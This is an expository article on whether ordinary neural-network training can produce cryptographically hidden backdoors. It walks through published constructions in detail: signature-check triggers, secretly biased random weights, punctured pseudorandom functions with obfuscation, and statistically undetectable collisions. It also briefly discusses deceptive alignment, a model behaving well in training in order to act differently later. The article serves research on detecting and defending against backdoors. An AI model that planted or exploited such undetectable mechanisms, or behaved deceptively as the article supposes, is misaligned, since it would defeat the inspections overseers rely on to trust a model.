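# Whether ordinary training can produce cryptographically hidden mechanisms in neural networks

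## Background on hidden mechanisms, secret keys and gradient descent

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who holds the weights can run the network on any input and follow every step of the calculation. Even with that access, cryptographers have shown, a dishonest trainer can use a secret key to plant behaviour that no efficient inspection of the weights will find. It is not known whether gradient descent, the standard method of training, could produce anything comparably hidden when nobody has tampered with the network.

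*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates dishonest training with a bank that pays a company to train a network to approve or refuse loans. The bank tests the network on applications it has not seen, and the accuracy is as promised. But the company has built the network so that a tiny change to any application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, gets the loan approved, and it sells the method for finding that change to applicants. Spot checks on ordinary applications will almost never find such a change. For some simple kinds of network, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even someone who studies every weight will not be able to tell that such a method exists.

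Now suppose the bank trains the network itself, on honest data and with standard software, and the network passes every test and inspection. Could there still be applications that it treats quite differently and that nobody can find? Nobody planted them or knows how to produce them, so if they exist, they are a by-product of ordinary training.

### How gradient descent sets the weights

Training begins with random weights. Without that randomness, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains, networks tend to get stuck in poor configurations. The training software runs the network on a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number for how far the outputs are from the right answers. For each weight it then works out how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed a little. The list of these rates is the gradient,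 ∇L(w), and the software moves all the weights a small step against it:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η sets the size of the step. The software repeats this with batch after batch until the network does well on the examples.

Only the examples in the training batches contribute to the gradient updates. An input that never appears in them, and resembles nothing that does, does not affect the weights, so the network's response to it is a side effect of the initial weights and the updates from other examples. The training procedure itself contains no secrets. The initial weights, the data, their order and each update completely determine the final weights, and a trainer who keeps all of these has a full training record.

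### Backdoors, triggers and keys

The terms "backdoor", "trigger" and "key" come from research on attacks. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only on certain rare inputs. A trigger is an input, or a change to an input, that sets off the behaviour. A key is secret information that makes it easy to find triggers or recognise the mechanism behind them. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor attack as two algorithms. The first trains the model and outputs a key, and the second uses that key to change any input slightly so that the model's answer flips.

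Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, put a number on "rare". Their work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. They compare an original function f with a backdoored version f\*. On inputs x from the ordinary distribution the two may disagree with probability at most ε, but on the trigger x\* they must disagree:

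P(f\*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*)

ARC took up the subject partly because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. Such a model would come from ordinary training, without an attacker, so ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats the training process as the attacker. ARC acknowledges that the analogy is limited because an unconstrained attacker always wins, and any particular constraint may describe real training poorly.

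### Efficient algorithms and two kinds of likeness

Modern cryptography tries to stop only opponents with limited time. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in the problem size n, such as n² or n³, so trying all 2ⁿ keys of n bits is not efficient. Cryptographers also tolerate a negligible probability of failure, meaning one that, for every constant c, eventually falls below 1/nᶜ as n grows, as 2⁻ⁿ does. Garg (2026) builds the rest of the subject on these two ideas in the Berkeley lecture notes *A Course in Theory of Cryptography*.

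They make it possible to say exactly when two things look alike. Suppose a tester A receives a sample from either distribution X or distribution Y and answers 1 or 0. The tester's advantage is

|Pr[A(X) = 1] − Pr[A(Y) = 1]|

X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. They are statistically close if every tester has only a small advantage, however long it runs. Garg (2024), in an earlier edition of *A Course in Theory of Cryptography*, proves that no tester's advantage can exceed the statistical distance between X and Y. This distance is half the sum, over all possible values v, of |Pr[X = v] − Pr[Y = v]|.

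Two distributions can be almost as far apart statistically as possible, yet no efficient tester can reliably tell them apart. A pseudorandom generator, which efficiently stretches a short random seed into a longer string, shows how. If it stretches n bits to 2n, it has at most 2ⁿ possible outputs among the 2²ⁿ strings of that length. A tester with unlimited time could list them all and would hardly ever be wrong. The output's statistical distance from true randomness is therefore at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, where the maximum is 1. An efficient tester does at most negligibly better than guessing.

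If backdoored and clean networks are only computationally indistinguishable, the weights may contain ample evidence of tampering that would take too long to extract. The weights contain hardly any such evidence if the networks are statistically close. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, achieve statistical closeness for one class of networks, although the best tester's advantage shrinks too slowly to count as negligible. An unlimited search of these networks would still find a trigger, but it would not settle whether anyone had put it there.

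### One-way functions, signatures and obfuscation

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). One candidate is raising a fixed element g of a suitable finite group to the power x. Computing gˣ is quick, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover x from it. Nearly all of cryptography requires one-way functions to exist.

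A pseudorandom function has a short key, and its outputs look random to any efficient observer without the key. Writing down a truly random function from n bits to n bits takes a table of n·2ⁿ bits, whereas a pseudorandom function can be specified with an n-bit key. The construction in Garg's notes applies a length-doubling generator to the key. It keeps the left half of the result if the first input bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1, then feeds that half back into the generator and repeats for each remaining bit. The observer in the definition may ask for outputs at inputs of its choice but may not look at the code. That restriction matters for neural networks because someone with white-box access, meaning access to all the weights, might be able to read the key directly from them.

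Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to sign messages, and anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature. The public key does not let them forge one efficiently. Valid pairs of message and signature therefore form a sparse set of inputs that are easy to recognise but hard to produce without the private key. An attacker wants the triggers for a hidden mechanism to have these properties.

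Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but its inner workings are unintelligible. The strongest form would hide everything except the program's inputs and outputs, but Wu (2018) notes in *CS355 Lecture 19* that this is impossible. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker notion. It guarantees that if two programs of equal size behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This does not directly guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden, but Christiano and colleagues combined it with a special kind of pseudorandom function to construct backdoors that efficient defenders cannot detect. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe such obfuscation exists, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting backdoor constructions as far from practical.

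### Four senses of "hidden"

People call a network's behaviour hidden in at least four different situations, and evidence about one of them can be quite irrelevant to another.

Sometimes the claim is about *unfindable inputs*, meaning that inputs with strange effects exist but no efficient algorithm can produce one. The mechanism itself may still be visible. In the simplest signature-based backdoor, a reader of the code can see a signature check attached to the network and test whether a given input would pass it, but making an input that passes requires the private key. A defender who could never find a trigger might therefore still recognise one when it arrives.

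An *unrecognisable mechanism* is one whose presence no efficient algorithm can establish from the weights. This is the strict meaning of "hidden mechanism", and Goldwasser and colleagues call the same property in a planted backdoor white-box undetectability. An unrecognisable mechanism does not always come with unfindable inputs. In one of Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions, the mechanism is well hidden and the key lets its holder flip the network's answer with a small change to the input. Bogdanov and colleagues report that an efficient attacker without the key can also find inputs with this kind of effect, and can do better than the key holder.

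A mechanism may also be *recognisable only with inside information* about how it was made. For a planted backdoor, that information is the attacker's key. ARC notes that, in its own construction, a defender with the key could easily tell the original function from the backdoored one. Ordinary training produces no key, and the closest equivalent is the training record.

Finally, a mechanism may only be *hard for people to read*, as most trained networks still are despite years of work on interpreting them. This is a much weaker claim than the others, since a computer program might easily find what a person cannot. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* relies on this difference between people and programs. For ARC, an explanation is a short string describing a network's structure that an algorithm can use, whether or not a person can read it.

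### What hardness results leave uncertain

Cryptographic hardness is asymptotic, meaning that it concerns what happens as the input length grows without limit. Garg gives the example of a one-way function altered to output 0 on every input up to some chosen length. Inverting it at those lengths is now trivial, but it still meets the definition of a one-way function because only finitely many inputs have changed. A trained network has one particular size, and an asymptotic hardness theorem can hold even if that size is one of the easy ones.

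If a fixed network has a trigger, an efficient algorithm for finding it exists, because a program with the trigger written into it can just print it. To avoid this problem, hardness results are about networks drawn at random from a family, with the search algorithm chosen before the draw. Strictly read, they therefore don't show that the trigger in any particular network is hard to find.

A user of that network would need an estimate of how long the best known attacks take at its actual size. Practical cryptography relies on such estimates, but few exist yet for neural networks. Bogdanov and colleagues tested search algorithms on random matrices with at most 100 columns, while the images in their demonstration have 784 pixels. They left the exact statistical distance at realistic sizes to later work.

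The assumptions are also unproved. Nobody has shown that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that can be checked efficiently but not found efficiently. Confidence in the assumptions rests on decades of failure to find efficient algorithms for problems such as factoring large numbers. Conversely, a network could be practically impossible to search even if no theorem shows that it is.

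### Four views on ordinary training

Researchers have put forward four views that bear on the question.

- Ordinary networks already contain hidden structure: Bogdanov and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that honestly trained networks of a certain type contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find such a pair.
- Gradient descent cannot build cryptographic functions, because these depend on exact and deliberate design of a kind that training on noisy data is unlikely to reach.
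- Trained networks can become obfuscated without any cryptography, in an informal sense that ARC considers much more plausible than the exact one and still a potential obstacle to detection.
- Every surprising behaviour of a network has an explanation, in ARC's sense of the word, somewhere in the network's structure.

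## What the attacker contributes in the known constructions

Every backdoor with a proof requires an attacker to do something that training software does not do. At one extreme, the attacker builds a whole circuit and attaches it to the model. At the other, the attacker changes only the source of random numbers. Whether training alone could produce something similar depends a good deal on what the proof requires the attacker to do.

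### A signature check attached to a classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their first construction through a simpler version that offers no real security. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one for each group. An extra circuit beside the classifier computes whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative coordinates and compares the results with the string. If all n match, a switch replaces the classifier's output with the answer that the attacker has encoded in the sign of one chosen coordinate. A given input matches a random string with probability only 2⁻ⁿ, but someone who knows the string can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. Anyone who reads the weights can find the string and use it too.

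A digital signature removes that weakness. The attacker generates a pair of keys, builds the public one into the network and treats each input as having three parts: the ordinary content w, one bit y for the desired answer, and n bits σ that may or may not be a signature. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

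To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs (w, y) with the private key and writes the signature into σ, which changes at most n + 1 bits. Anyone who found an input on which h̃ and h disagree would have forged a signature, so an efficient observer who sees only outputs cannot tell the two models apart. Neither the weights nor the attacker's triggers for other inputs would help an observer find a new trigger.

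The check is visible in the weights, so this construction makes the inputs unfindable but leaves the mechanism recognisable. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to implement one lattice-based signature check as a four-layer network of threshold and sine units. They expect this network to look more like a naturally trained one, but they could not prove it.

The attacker needs no training data for any of this and can add the check to a finished classifier. A result about removing backdoors hints at whether training would ever build such a check. Goldwasser and colleagues considered a client who receives the network and trains it further to disrupt any hidden mechanism. The client can't produce valid signatures, so the signature circuit's output is negative on every input the client can produce. If the circuit ends in a ReLU, which passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero,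 the loss has zero gradient with respect to the weights inside the circuit, and further training leaves the check unchanged.

Likewise, a partly built check that does not activate on any training example receives no gradient that would complete it. Gradient descent would preserve such a circuit if someone inserted it, but that is no reason to expect gradient descent to build one.

An attacker can even protect an entire network this way. Goldwasser and colleagues run three copies of a network side by side and output the majority vote. Changing any single weight can then affect at most one vote, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero for every loss function. This too is deliberate design, since the network no longer learns.

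### Random weights drawn to fit a secret

In their white-box constructions, Goldwasser and colleagues leave the training program alone and tamper only with its random numbers. One of these uses a network with a single hidden layer of m ReLU units. The honest trainer draws each unit's weight vector gᵢ from N(0, I), meaning that its d coordinates are independent standard normal variables, and never changes these weights afterwards. The network gives a positive classification if

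(1/m) Σᵢ ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) > τ

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of weights and input, and the trainer sets the threshold τ from the data.

The attacker first chooses a secret unit vector v with only k of its d coordinates nonzero, where k is at most about √d. The attacker then draws the weight vectors from N(0, I + θvvᵀ). This distribution differs from the honest one only in its variance along v, which is 1 + θ instead of 1. The threshold is set exactly as before. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker replaces x with x + λv, where λ controls the size of the change.

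The effect arises because a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average of σ/√(2π) after a ReLU. For an ordinary input of length 1 at right angles to v, σ is 1 and the network's average is about 0.40. After the change, σ becomes √(1 + λ²(1 + θ)). With θ = 1 and λ = 2, σ is 3 and the average rises to about 1.20, well above any sensible threshold.

However, the honest network's average is almost as easy to raise. Adding a vector of length 2 in any direction at right angles to x raises it to about 0.89. In a wide network, nearly all ordinary inputs give averages close to 0.40, so a useful threshold has to be near there too, and both this change and the key's cross it. The key raises the average to at most √(1 + θ) times what an arbitrary direction gives. Goldwasser and colleagues offer this construction as an illustration and say they made no effort to optimise it. It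 is evidence for an unrecognisable mechanism, but its triggers are not hard to find.

The mechanism is hard to recognise because telling the two sets of weights apart is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of detecting extra variance along an unknown direction with few nonzero coordinates. Its presumed hardness rests on that of another problem, planted clique, in which a tester sees a random graph on n vertices and must decide whether someone has added edges to connect every pair of vertices in a hidden group. Nobody knows an efficient method for groups much smaller than √n.

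Goldwasser and colleagues treat sparse PCA as hard for constant θ when m is proportional to d. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, assume hardness in a narrower range, where θ is of smaller order than k√(log d / t) and t is the number of samples, which here are the m weight vectors. If k is well below √d, θ must therefore shrink as the network grows, and the key's small advantage shrinks with it. If θ didn't shrink, a tester could pick out the coordinates of v by their slightly raised variance.

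A companion construction gives the key a more dramatic effect. Its hidden units compute cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)), where b is a random shift. The attacker chooses a secret vector s and then draws weight vectors g for which ⟨g, s⟩ is always very close to half an odd number, such as 3/2 or −7/2. Adding s to the input moves the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π:

cos(2π(⟨g, x + s⟩ + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

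Every hidden unit changes sign, so the classification flips. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary ones would require an efficient algorithm for problems about short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, on which much of modern cryptography relies. Even so, this is the construction in which Bogdanov and colleagues reported that someone without the key can do better than the key holder. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can also obtain the key s by subtracting the first from the second.

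In both constructions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. This is worrying for the client, because the network could have a backdoor even if the trainer proved that it ran the prescribed program on the prescribed data. The attack fails if the random numbers are generated honestly, so the client would have to certify them too, for instance by supplying them.

Both networks are also much simpler than modern ones. They have one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive such training. The definition of undetectability is also harder to apply to fully trained networks, because it compares backdoored weights with the distribution of honest ones, and Choudhary and colleagues point out that nobody can write down that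 distribution for these networks.

### A function punctured at one point

Christiano and colleagues give the attacker a harder task, because their defender also receives an input and must decide whether it is the trigger. The trigger x\* is a random string of n bits that the attacker cannot choose. They prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there are polynomial-size circuits for which no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

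The construction uses a pseudorandom function C_K with key K and a single output bit. The key's owner must be able to "puncture" K at a chosen input x\*. The punctured key still computes C_K correctly on every other input, but an efficient observer who has only the punctured key cannot distinguish C_K(x\*) from a random bit.

The pseudorandom function in Garg's notes can be punctured in this way. It uses the input's bits, one at a time, to choose successive halves of a generator's output. To puncture it at x\*, the owner withholds the key and hands over the half not chosen at each of the n steps toward x\*. Any other input departs from that path at some step, and its value can be computed from the half handed over for that step, but none of these halves leads to x\*.

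The proof involves three circuits, each the output of an obfuscator:

- f computes C_K directly, using the full key.
- f̃ uses the punctured key on every input except x\*, where it returns a stored bit equal to C_K(x\*).
- f\* is the same as f̃ except that its stored bit has the opposite value, 1 − C_K(x\*).

The honest circuit is f and the backdoored one is f\*. They disagree on one input out of 2ⁿ. The circuit f̃ is a stepping stone that nobody would ever release. It behaves exactly as f does, but its internal layout is that of f\*. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender cannot tell an honest pair, meaning f with a random input x, from a backdoored pair, meaning f\* with its trigger:

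(f, x) ≡ (f, x\*) ≈ (f̃, x\*) ≈ (f\*, x\*)

Here ≡ means that the distributions are identical and ≈ that they are computationally indistinguishable.

The first link holds because f was fixed without reference to x\*, so the trigger is just another random input to f.

Replacing f with f̃ changes how the circuit works but not its outputs. If the attacker pads the smaller program to the size of the larger before obfuscating, indistinguishability obfuscation ensures that no efficient algorithm can tell whether the obfuscated circuit contains the full key or a punctured key with one stored answer.

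The last link flips the stored bit, which does change the function. If an efficient tester could notice the change, someone with only x\*, the punctured key and a bit of unknown origin could store that bit as the answer, obfuscate the program and run the tester on it. The result would help them tell whether the bit was the true value of C_K(x\*) or a coin toss. Puncturing rules that out, so no such tester exists. Each link adds at most a negligible advantage, so the total advantage across the chain is also negligible.

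The argument fails if the defender has the original key K. The defender can then compute C_K on any input and compare the result with the model's output. The two disagree on x\*, so a single evaluation there exposes the change. The attacker must therefore keep the full key out of f\*, because obfuscation alone might not protect it. Even with K, finding the trigger x\* by comparing C_K and f\* on random inputs would take about 2ⁿ attempts, since they agree on the other 2ⁿ − 1 inputs. So the mechanism is recognisable only with inside information, which Christiano and colleagues suggest the training process might supply for a trained model.

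The attacker engineers a great deal here, including the honest circuit f, which is an obfuscated pseudorandom function that no one would train a network to compute. The theorem shows that no defence can work for every circuit of polynomial size, but a defence might still work for the much narrower set of networks produced by training on a useful task. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction.

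### An honest model that is already obfuscated

Goldwasser and colleagues considered whether an attacker could obfuscate their signature check within a useful classifier, and concluded that indistinguishability obfuscation was not enough on its own. It guarantees that the obfuscated versions of two programs are hard to tell apart only if the programs behave the same, and a backdoored classifier behaves differently from the original on its triggers.

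In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues get around this by changing what counts as an honest model. They suppose that companies obfuscate every network before releasing it, to protect trade secrets and private training data. An honest company trains a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest company does the same but inserts a backdoor into the circuit just before obfuscating it.

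The inserted check looks at the least significant bits of the input, where changes are hardest to notice. The company picks a random seed s and a pair of signature keys. It stores G(s), where G is a pseudorandom generator whose output is twice as long as its seed. The backdoor activates if one part of the least significant bits is a seed that produces G(s) and another part is a valid signature of the rest of the input. The circuit then returns whatever the company wants. On all other inputs, it returns the original network's answer.

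The generator provides a problem that is hard when drawn at random. Replacing it with a hard logical puzzle, which has a solution in the backdoored model and none in the honest one, would be simpler but would fail. As Kalavasis and colleagues explain, a quick tester could have the solution to that particular puzzle written into it.

It also makes the proof short. The proof first replaces the stored value G(s) with a truly random string r of the same length, a change no efficient test can detect. The generator can produce so few of the possible strings that r is almost certainly not one of them. In that case the check never succeeds, and the circuit behaves exactly like the original on every input. Once obfuscated, these two circuits are indistinguishable. Together, the two steps show that no efficient test can tell the obfuscated backdoored circuit from the obfuscated original.

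The company adds the signature so that someone who sees one trigger, and learns the seed from it, still cannot make triggers for other inputs. The signature does not help hide the mechanism. With both parts in place, the inputs that activate the backdoor cannot be found, its mechanism cannot be recognised, and it works with any training method. None of the earlier constructions has all three properties.

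The construction requires an honest model unlike any that people train today, because it converts a circuit back into a ReLU network. ReLU networks compute continuous functions, but the binary digits of a number jump between 0 and 1, so a network cannot read them correctly at every point. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore have the network run the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input, where n is the number of input coordinates, and output the median result. An inspector could easily see that someone had compiled such a network from a circuit. The theorem only prevents the inspector from working out whether the company had inserted a backdoor first. If other companies released ordinary trained networks, the obfuscation would itself be a reason for suspicion. Bogdanov and colleagues similarly criticise the construction's honest models as contrived.

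### How the attacker's inputs compare with ordinary training

| Construction | What the attacker supplies | The nearest thing in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check, by Goldwasser and colleagues | A key pair, an exact verification circuit and a switch | Nothing, since the examples never exercise such a circuit |
| Random hidden layer, by Goldwasser and colleagues | A secret vector and random weights drawn to fit it | Random initial weights that nobody has shaped |
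| Punctured function, by Christiano and colleagues | A function key, an exception at one input and an obfuscator | A training record in place of the key, but no obfuscator |
| Planted circuit, by Kalavasis and colleagues | A seed and a key pair, built into a check before obfuscation | Weights that are hard to read without any obfuscation |

Of the attacker's contributions, ordinary training comes closest to supplying the secret-dependent weights, because honest trainers also start with random numbers. But the attacker picks the secret first and then draws weights that depend on it, while honest weights could fit a secret only by chance. In the cosine construction, they almost certainly don't. A working key s needs the fractional part of ⟨g, s⟩ to be close to one half for every hidden unit's weight vector g, and for an honest weight vector it could be anything. With far more hidden units than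 nonzero coordinates in s, hardly any honest network has such a key. The honest and backdoored weights are very different statistically, but efficient testers cannot detect the difference. In other constructions, such as Bogdanov and colleagues', the two distributions are statistically close, so most honest networks must also contain whatever structure the attacker plants.

Ordinary training has no counterpart to the attacker's exact circuits. A network might well learn a looser mechanism that responds to rare inputs, but these proofs would not apply to it. They show that a successful search would forge a signature or break a generator. That does not follow for a mechanism that only roughly resembles a signature check, so ordinary optimisation might find its triggers.

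Obfuscation has no clear counterpart in ordinary training. Training does not start from a finished program, and no step rewrites one to conceal how it works. Nobody has shown that gradient descent has the property that defines an indistinguishability obfuscator. Training does produce networks that people struggle to understand, so it may partly imitate the effect of obfuscation. How closely it does so depends on whether those networks are also hard for algorithms to analyze.

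## The case that ordinary networks already contain hidden structure

The backdoored networks in Bogdanov and colleagues' July 2026 paper are statistically close to honest ones. The paper therefore also makes the strongest case so far that a network can contain something that nobody put there and that no efficient algorithm will find.

A collision is a pair of different inputs for which the network gives almost identical outputs. Nearly all networks of the right type have collisions whose outputs are much closer together than those of any collision an efficient algorithm can find. This is evidence about unfindable inputs rather than an unrecognisable mechanism, because an inspector can be almost certain in advance that the collisions exist.

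### Three conditions on the network

The result covers networks of the form F(x) = g(Ax). The input x is a list of n numbers. The first layer multiplies x by a matrix A to get m features, where m is smaller than n, and g stands for all the later layers.

The first condition is that the entries of A are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution and that training never changes them. Such frozen random layers are useful because they can reduce the number of coordinates while approximately preserving the distances between points. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this works as long as the points are chosen independently of the matrix and their number is at most exponential in m.

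Secondly, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances much. For some positive constants a and b, and any two feature vectors u and v,

a‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ b‖u − v‖

Training may otherwise change g freely. The lower bound ensures that two inputs with nearly equal outputs also have nearly equal features, so every close collision comes from the first layer. An ordinary ReLU violates the bound because it turns all negative values into zero, but a leaky ReLU satisfies it by multiplying them by a small slope such as 0.01. The later layers also can't reduce the number of coordinates, which excludes the usual classifier with ten outputs.

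Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, like pixel values from 0 to 255. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains why both parts matter. Since A has more columns than rows, simple linear algebra finds a nonzero x with Ax = 0. If fractions are allowed, anyone can shrink that x to fit within the bound. If whole numbers of any size are allowed, anyone can scale x up until rounding it to whole numbers makes hardly any difference. With both restrictions, rounding leaves an error that nobody knows how to remove efficiently.

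### What Theorem 7 guarantees

Theorem 7, the paper's main result, shows that any efficient training procedure for such networks can be converted into a backdoored version. The two versions train the network the same way except in how they draw A. The backdoored version also outputs a secret sign vector z, whose n entries are each +1 or −1. For any input x, the inputs x and x + z collide.

The statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks, with all their weights visible, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem also bounds the backdoor's strength, which is the size of the closest output gap an efficient algorithm can reach without z, divided by the gap that z gives. For a network with d layers and leaky slope s, the strength is at least of the order of

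sᵈ · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1))

where ε is any positive constant and γ limits how unevenly each later weight matrix stretches different directions.

The term 2^(n/m) grows quickly as the first layer compresses more, but depth reduces the theorem's strength. With a slope of 0.01, each layer reduces that strength by a factor of 100, so at n/m = 20 three layers cancel the exponential term. The theorem is strongest when the compression is extreme. In the paper's illustration, m is √n, the depth is n^(1/4), and the strength grows exponentially with m.

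Because backdoored and honestly trained networks are statistically close, this result about attackers also implies one about honest networks. A tester with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ sign vectors and check whether any of them gives a close collision. Every backdoored network has such a vector. If honest networks often had none, the tester could tell the two kinds apart better than the theorem allows, so nearly every honest network must have one too. This argument would fail if the two kinds were only computationally indistinguishable, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' cosine construction, because the search takes exponential time.

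### Counting the collisions

A direct count leads to the same conclusion and shows how many collisions to expect. For a fixed sign vector z, each entry of Az is a sum of n independent standard normal variables, some with their signs reversed, so it is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √n. A sign vector z is a solution if every entry of Az lies between −κ√n and κ√n, where κ is small.

For a single entry, the probability of this is the probability q that a standard normal variable lies between −κ and κ. When κ is small, q ≈ κ√(2/π), or about 0.8κ. The m rows of A are independent, so z is a solution with probability qᵐ. There are 2ⁿ sign vectors, so the expected number of solutions N is

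E[N] = 2ⁿ · qᵐ

This equals 1 when q = 2^(−n/m), so κ is about 1.25 · 2^(−n/m). Solutions are plentiful above that threshold and soon disappear below it.

In a network with n = 1000 inputs and m = 50 features, n/m = 20. If κ = 2 · 2⁻²⁰, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, then q is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and E[N] is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰. About ten billion sign vectors should therefore bring every entry of Az within 6 × 10⁻⁵ of zero, while a typical sign vector gives entries near 32. With about 10³⁰¹ sign vectors in total, a random one works with probability around 10⁻²⁹¹, so guessing won't find one. The threshold is also sharp, because halving κ divides the expected number by 2⁵⁰, to about 0.00001.

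An average could mislead if a few unusual matrices had nearly all the solutions. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this out by calculating how often two sign vectors are solutions of the same matrix. Most pairs of sign vectors are nearly uncorrelated, and for them the two events are almost independent. When κ is small but safely above the threshold, the calculation gives approximately

E[N²] / E[N]² ≈ 1/√(1 − m/n)

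In the example this is 1.026, so the number of solutions varies by only about 16% between matrices. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 97% of honest matrices have a solution.

The same figures limit how well any tester could detect the attacker's tampering at this size. The attacker chooses z first and then draws a matrix for which z is a solution, so a matrix with twice as many solutions is twice as likely to come up. Since the number of solutions hardly varies between matrices, the attacker's matrices are distributed almost like honest ones, and no tester, however slow, can have an advantage above about 8%. Simply checking the sum of the squared weights gives an advantage of about 6%, because forcing Az toward zero lowers that sum by about 50 out of 50,000.

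### Why the collisions should be hard to find

Bansal and Spencer's method, the best efficient one known, reaches a κ of roughly √(m/n). In the example, that would mean entries of Az up to about 7, whereas 6 × 10⁻⁵ is possible with other sign vectors. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) links this gap to problems cryptographers have studied for decades.

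A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. Given a basis of long vectors, it is hard to find a short vector in the lattice when there are many dimensions, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm that gets even moderately close to the shortest. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show how a program that finds solutions for random matrices would help with any lattice, including the hardest ones:

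1. Start with an arbitrary lattice in m dimensions and draw n random points from a wide normal distribution.
2. Record only where each point falls within its cell of the lattice. If the distribution is wide enough, these positions look uniformly random whatever the lattice is, and together they form a random matrix.
3. Give this matrix to the program, which returns a choice of signs that makes the signed sum of its columns nearly zero.
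4. Add up the original points with the same signs. The total is very close to a lattice point, and a small correction gives a lattice vector shorter than those in the starting basis.

Repeating this yields shorter and shorter vectors. So if lattice problems are hard in the worst case, solutions for random matrices are hard to find on average. Bogdanov and colleagues state their result under the learning-with-errors assumption, which rests on the same lattice problems.

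The proof doesn't establish hardness for n = 1000 and m = 50. It requires n to exceed a fixed power of m, and that power is larger for finer distinctions. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open the case where n is only a constant multiple of m. At this size the reduction would also start from lattice problems in 50 dimensions, which existing algorithms solve easily. The collisions may still be very hard to find, since searching for z directly with lattice methods would require working in about 1000 dimensions.

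There is also some evidence of hardness when the ratio of n to m is fixed. Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) prove an overlap gap property, which means that sufficiently good solutions can't lie at certain intermediate angles to one another. This rules out algorithms whose answer changes only slightly when the matrix changes slightly, because such an algorithm would at some point have to give a solution at one of the forbidden angles. Many of the best known methods are of this type. However, the property doesn't prove hardness in general, since Gaussian elimination efficiently solves some linear problems that have it.

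### What the experiments tested

Bogdanov and colleagues planted a sign vector in matrices with n = 100 and ran three simple search methods on them. The first takes the shortest column. The second goes through the columns in order and tries to keep a running total small. The third solves Ax = 0 with fractions allowed and rounds the answer. For the last two, they kept the best of 100 runs. A lower score means a smaller Az and thus a closer collision.

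| Features m | Planted vector | Shortest column | Running total | Solve and round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vector did better by a factor of several hundred million, which the paper rounds to 10⁹. This result is much more informative about planted backdoors than about honest networks. At n = 100 and m = 10, the formula above gives a threshold for κ near 0.001, and the planted vector's κ is around a million times smaller, so an honest matrix of that size would practically never contain a vector this good. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that planted and honest matrices cannot be statistically close at such small κ, although they think it plausible that no efficient tester could tell them apart.

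A fourth test is more relevant to honest matrices. LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, always finds the planted vector if κ is small enough. In experiments with n up to 50 and about 3.3 times as many inputs as features, it failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3), which is 10⁻⁵ for n = 50. Honest matrices of this shape have solutions only when κ is at least about 0.12, well within the range where LLL failed. However, there are only 2⁵⁰ sign vectors at this size, so a large computer could try them all.

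The researchers also trained a full network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Its frozen first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 features. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The three conditions therefore still allow useful learning. But the ratio of pixels to features, n/m, is only about 3, which is too low for Theorem 7 to guarantee any strength.

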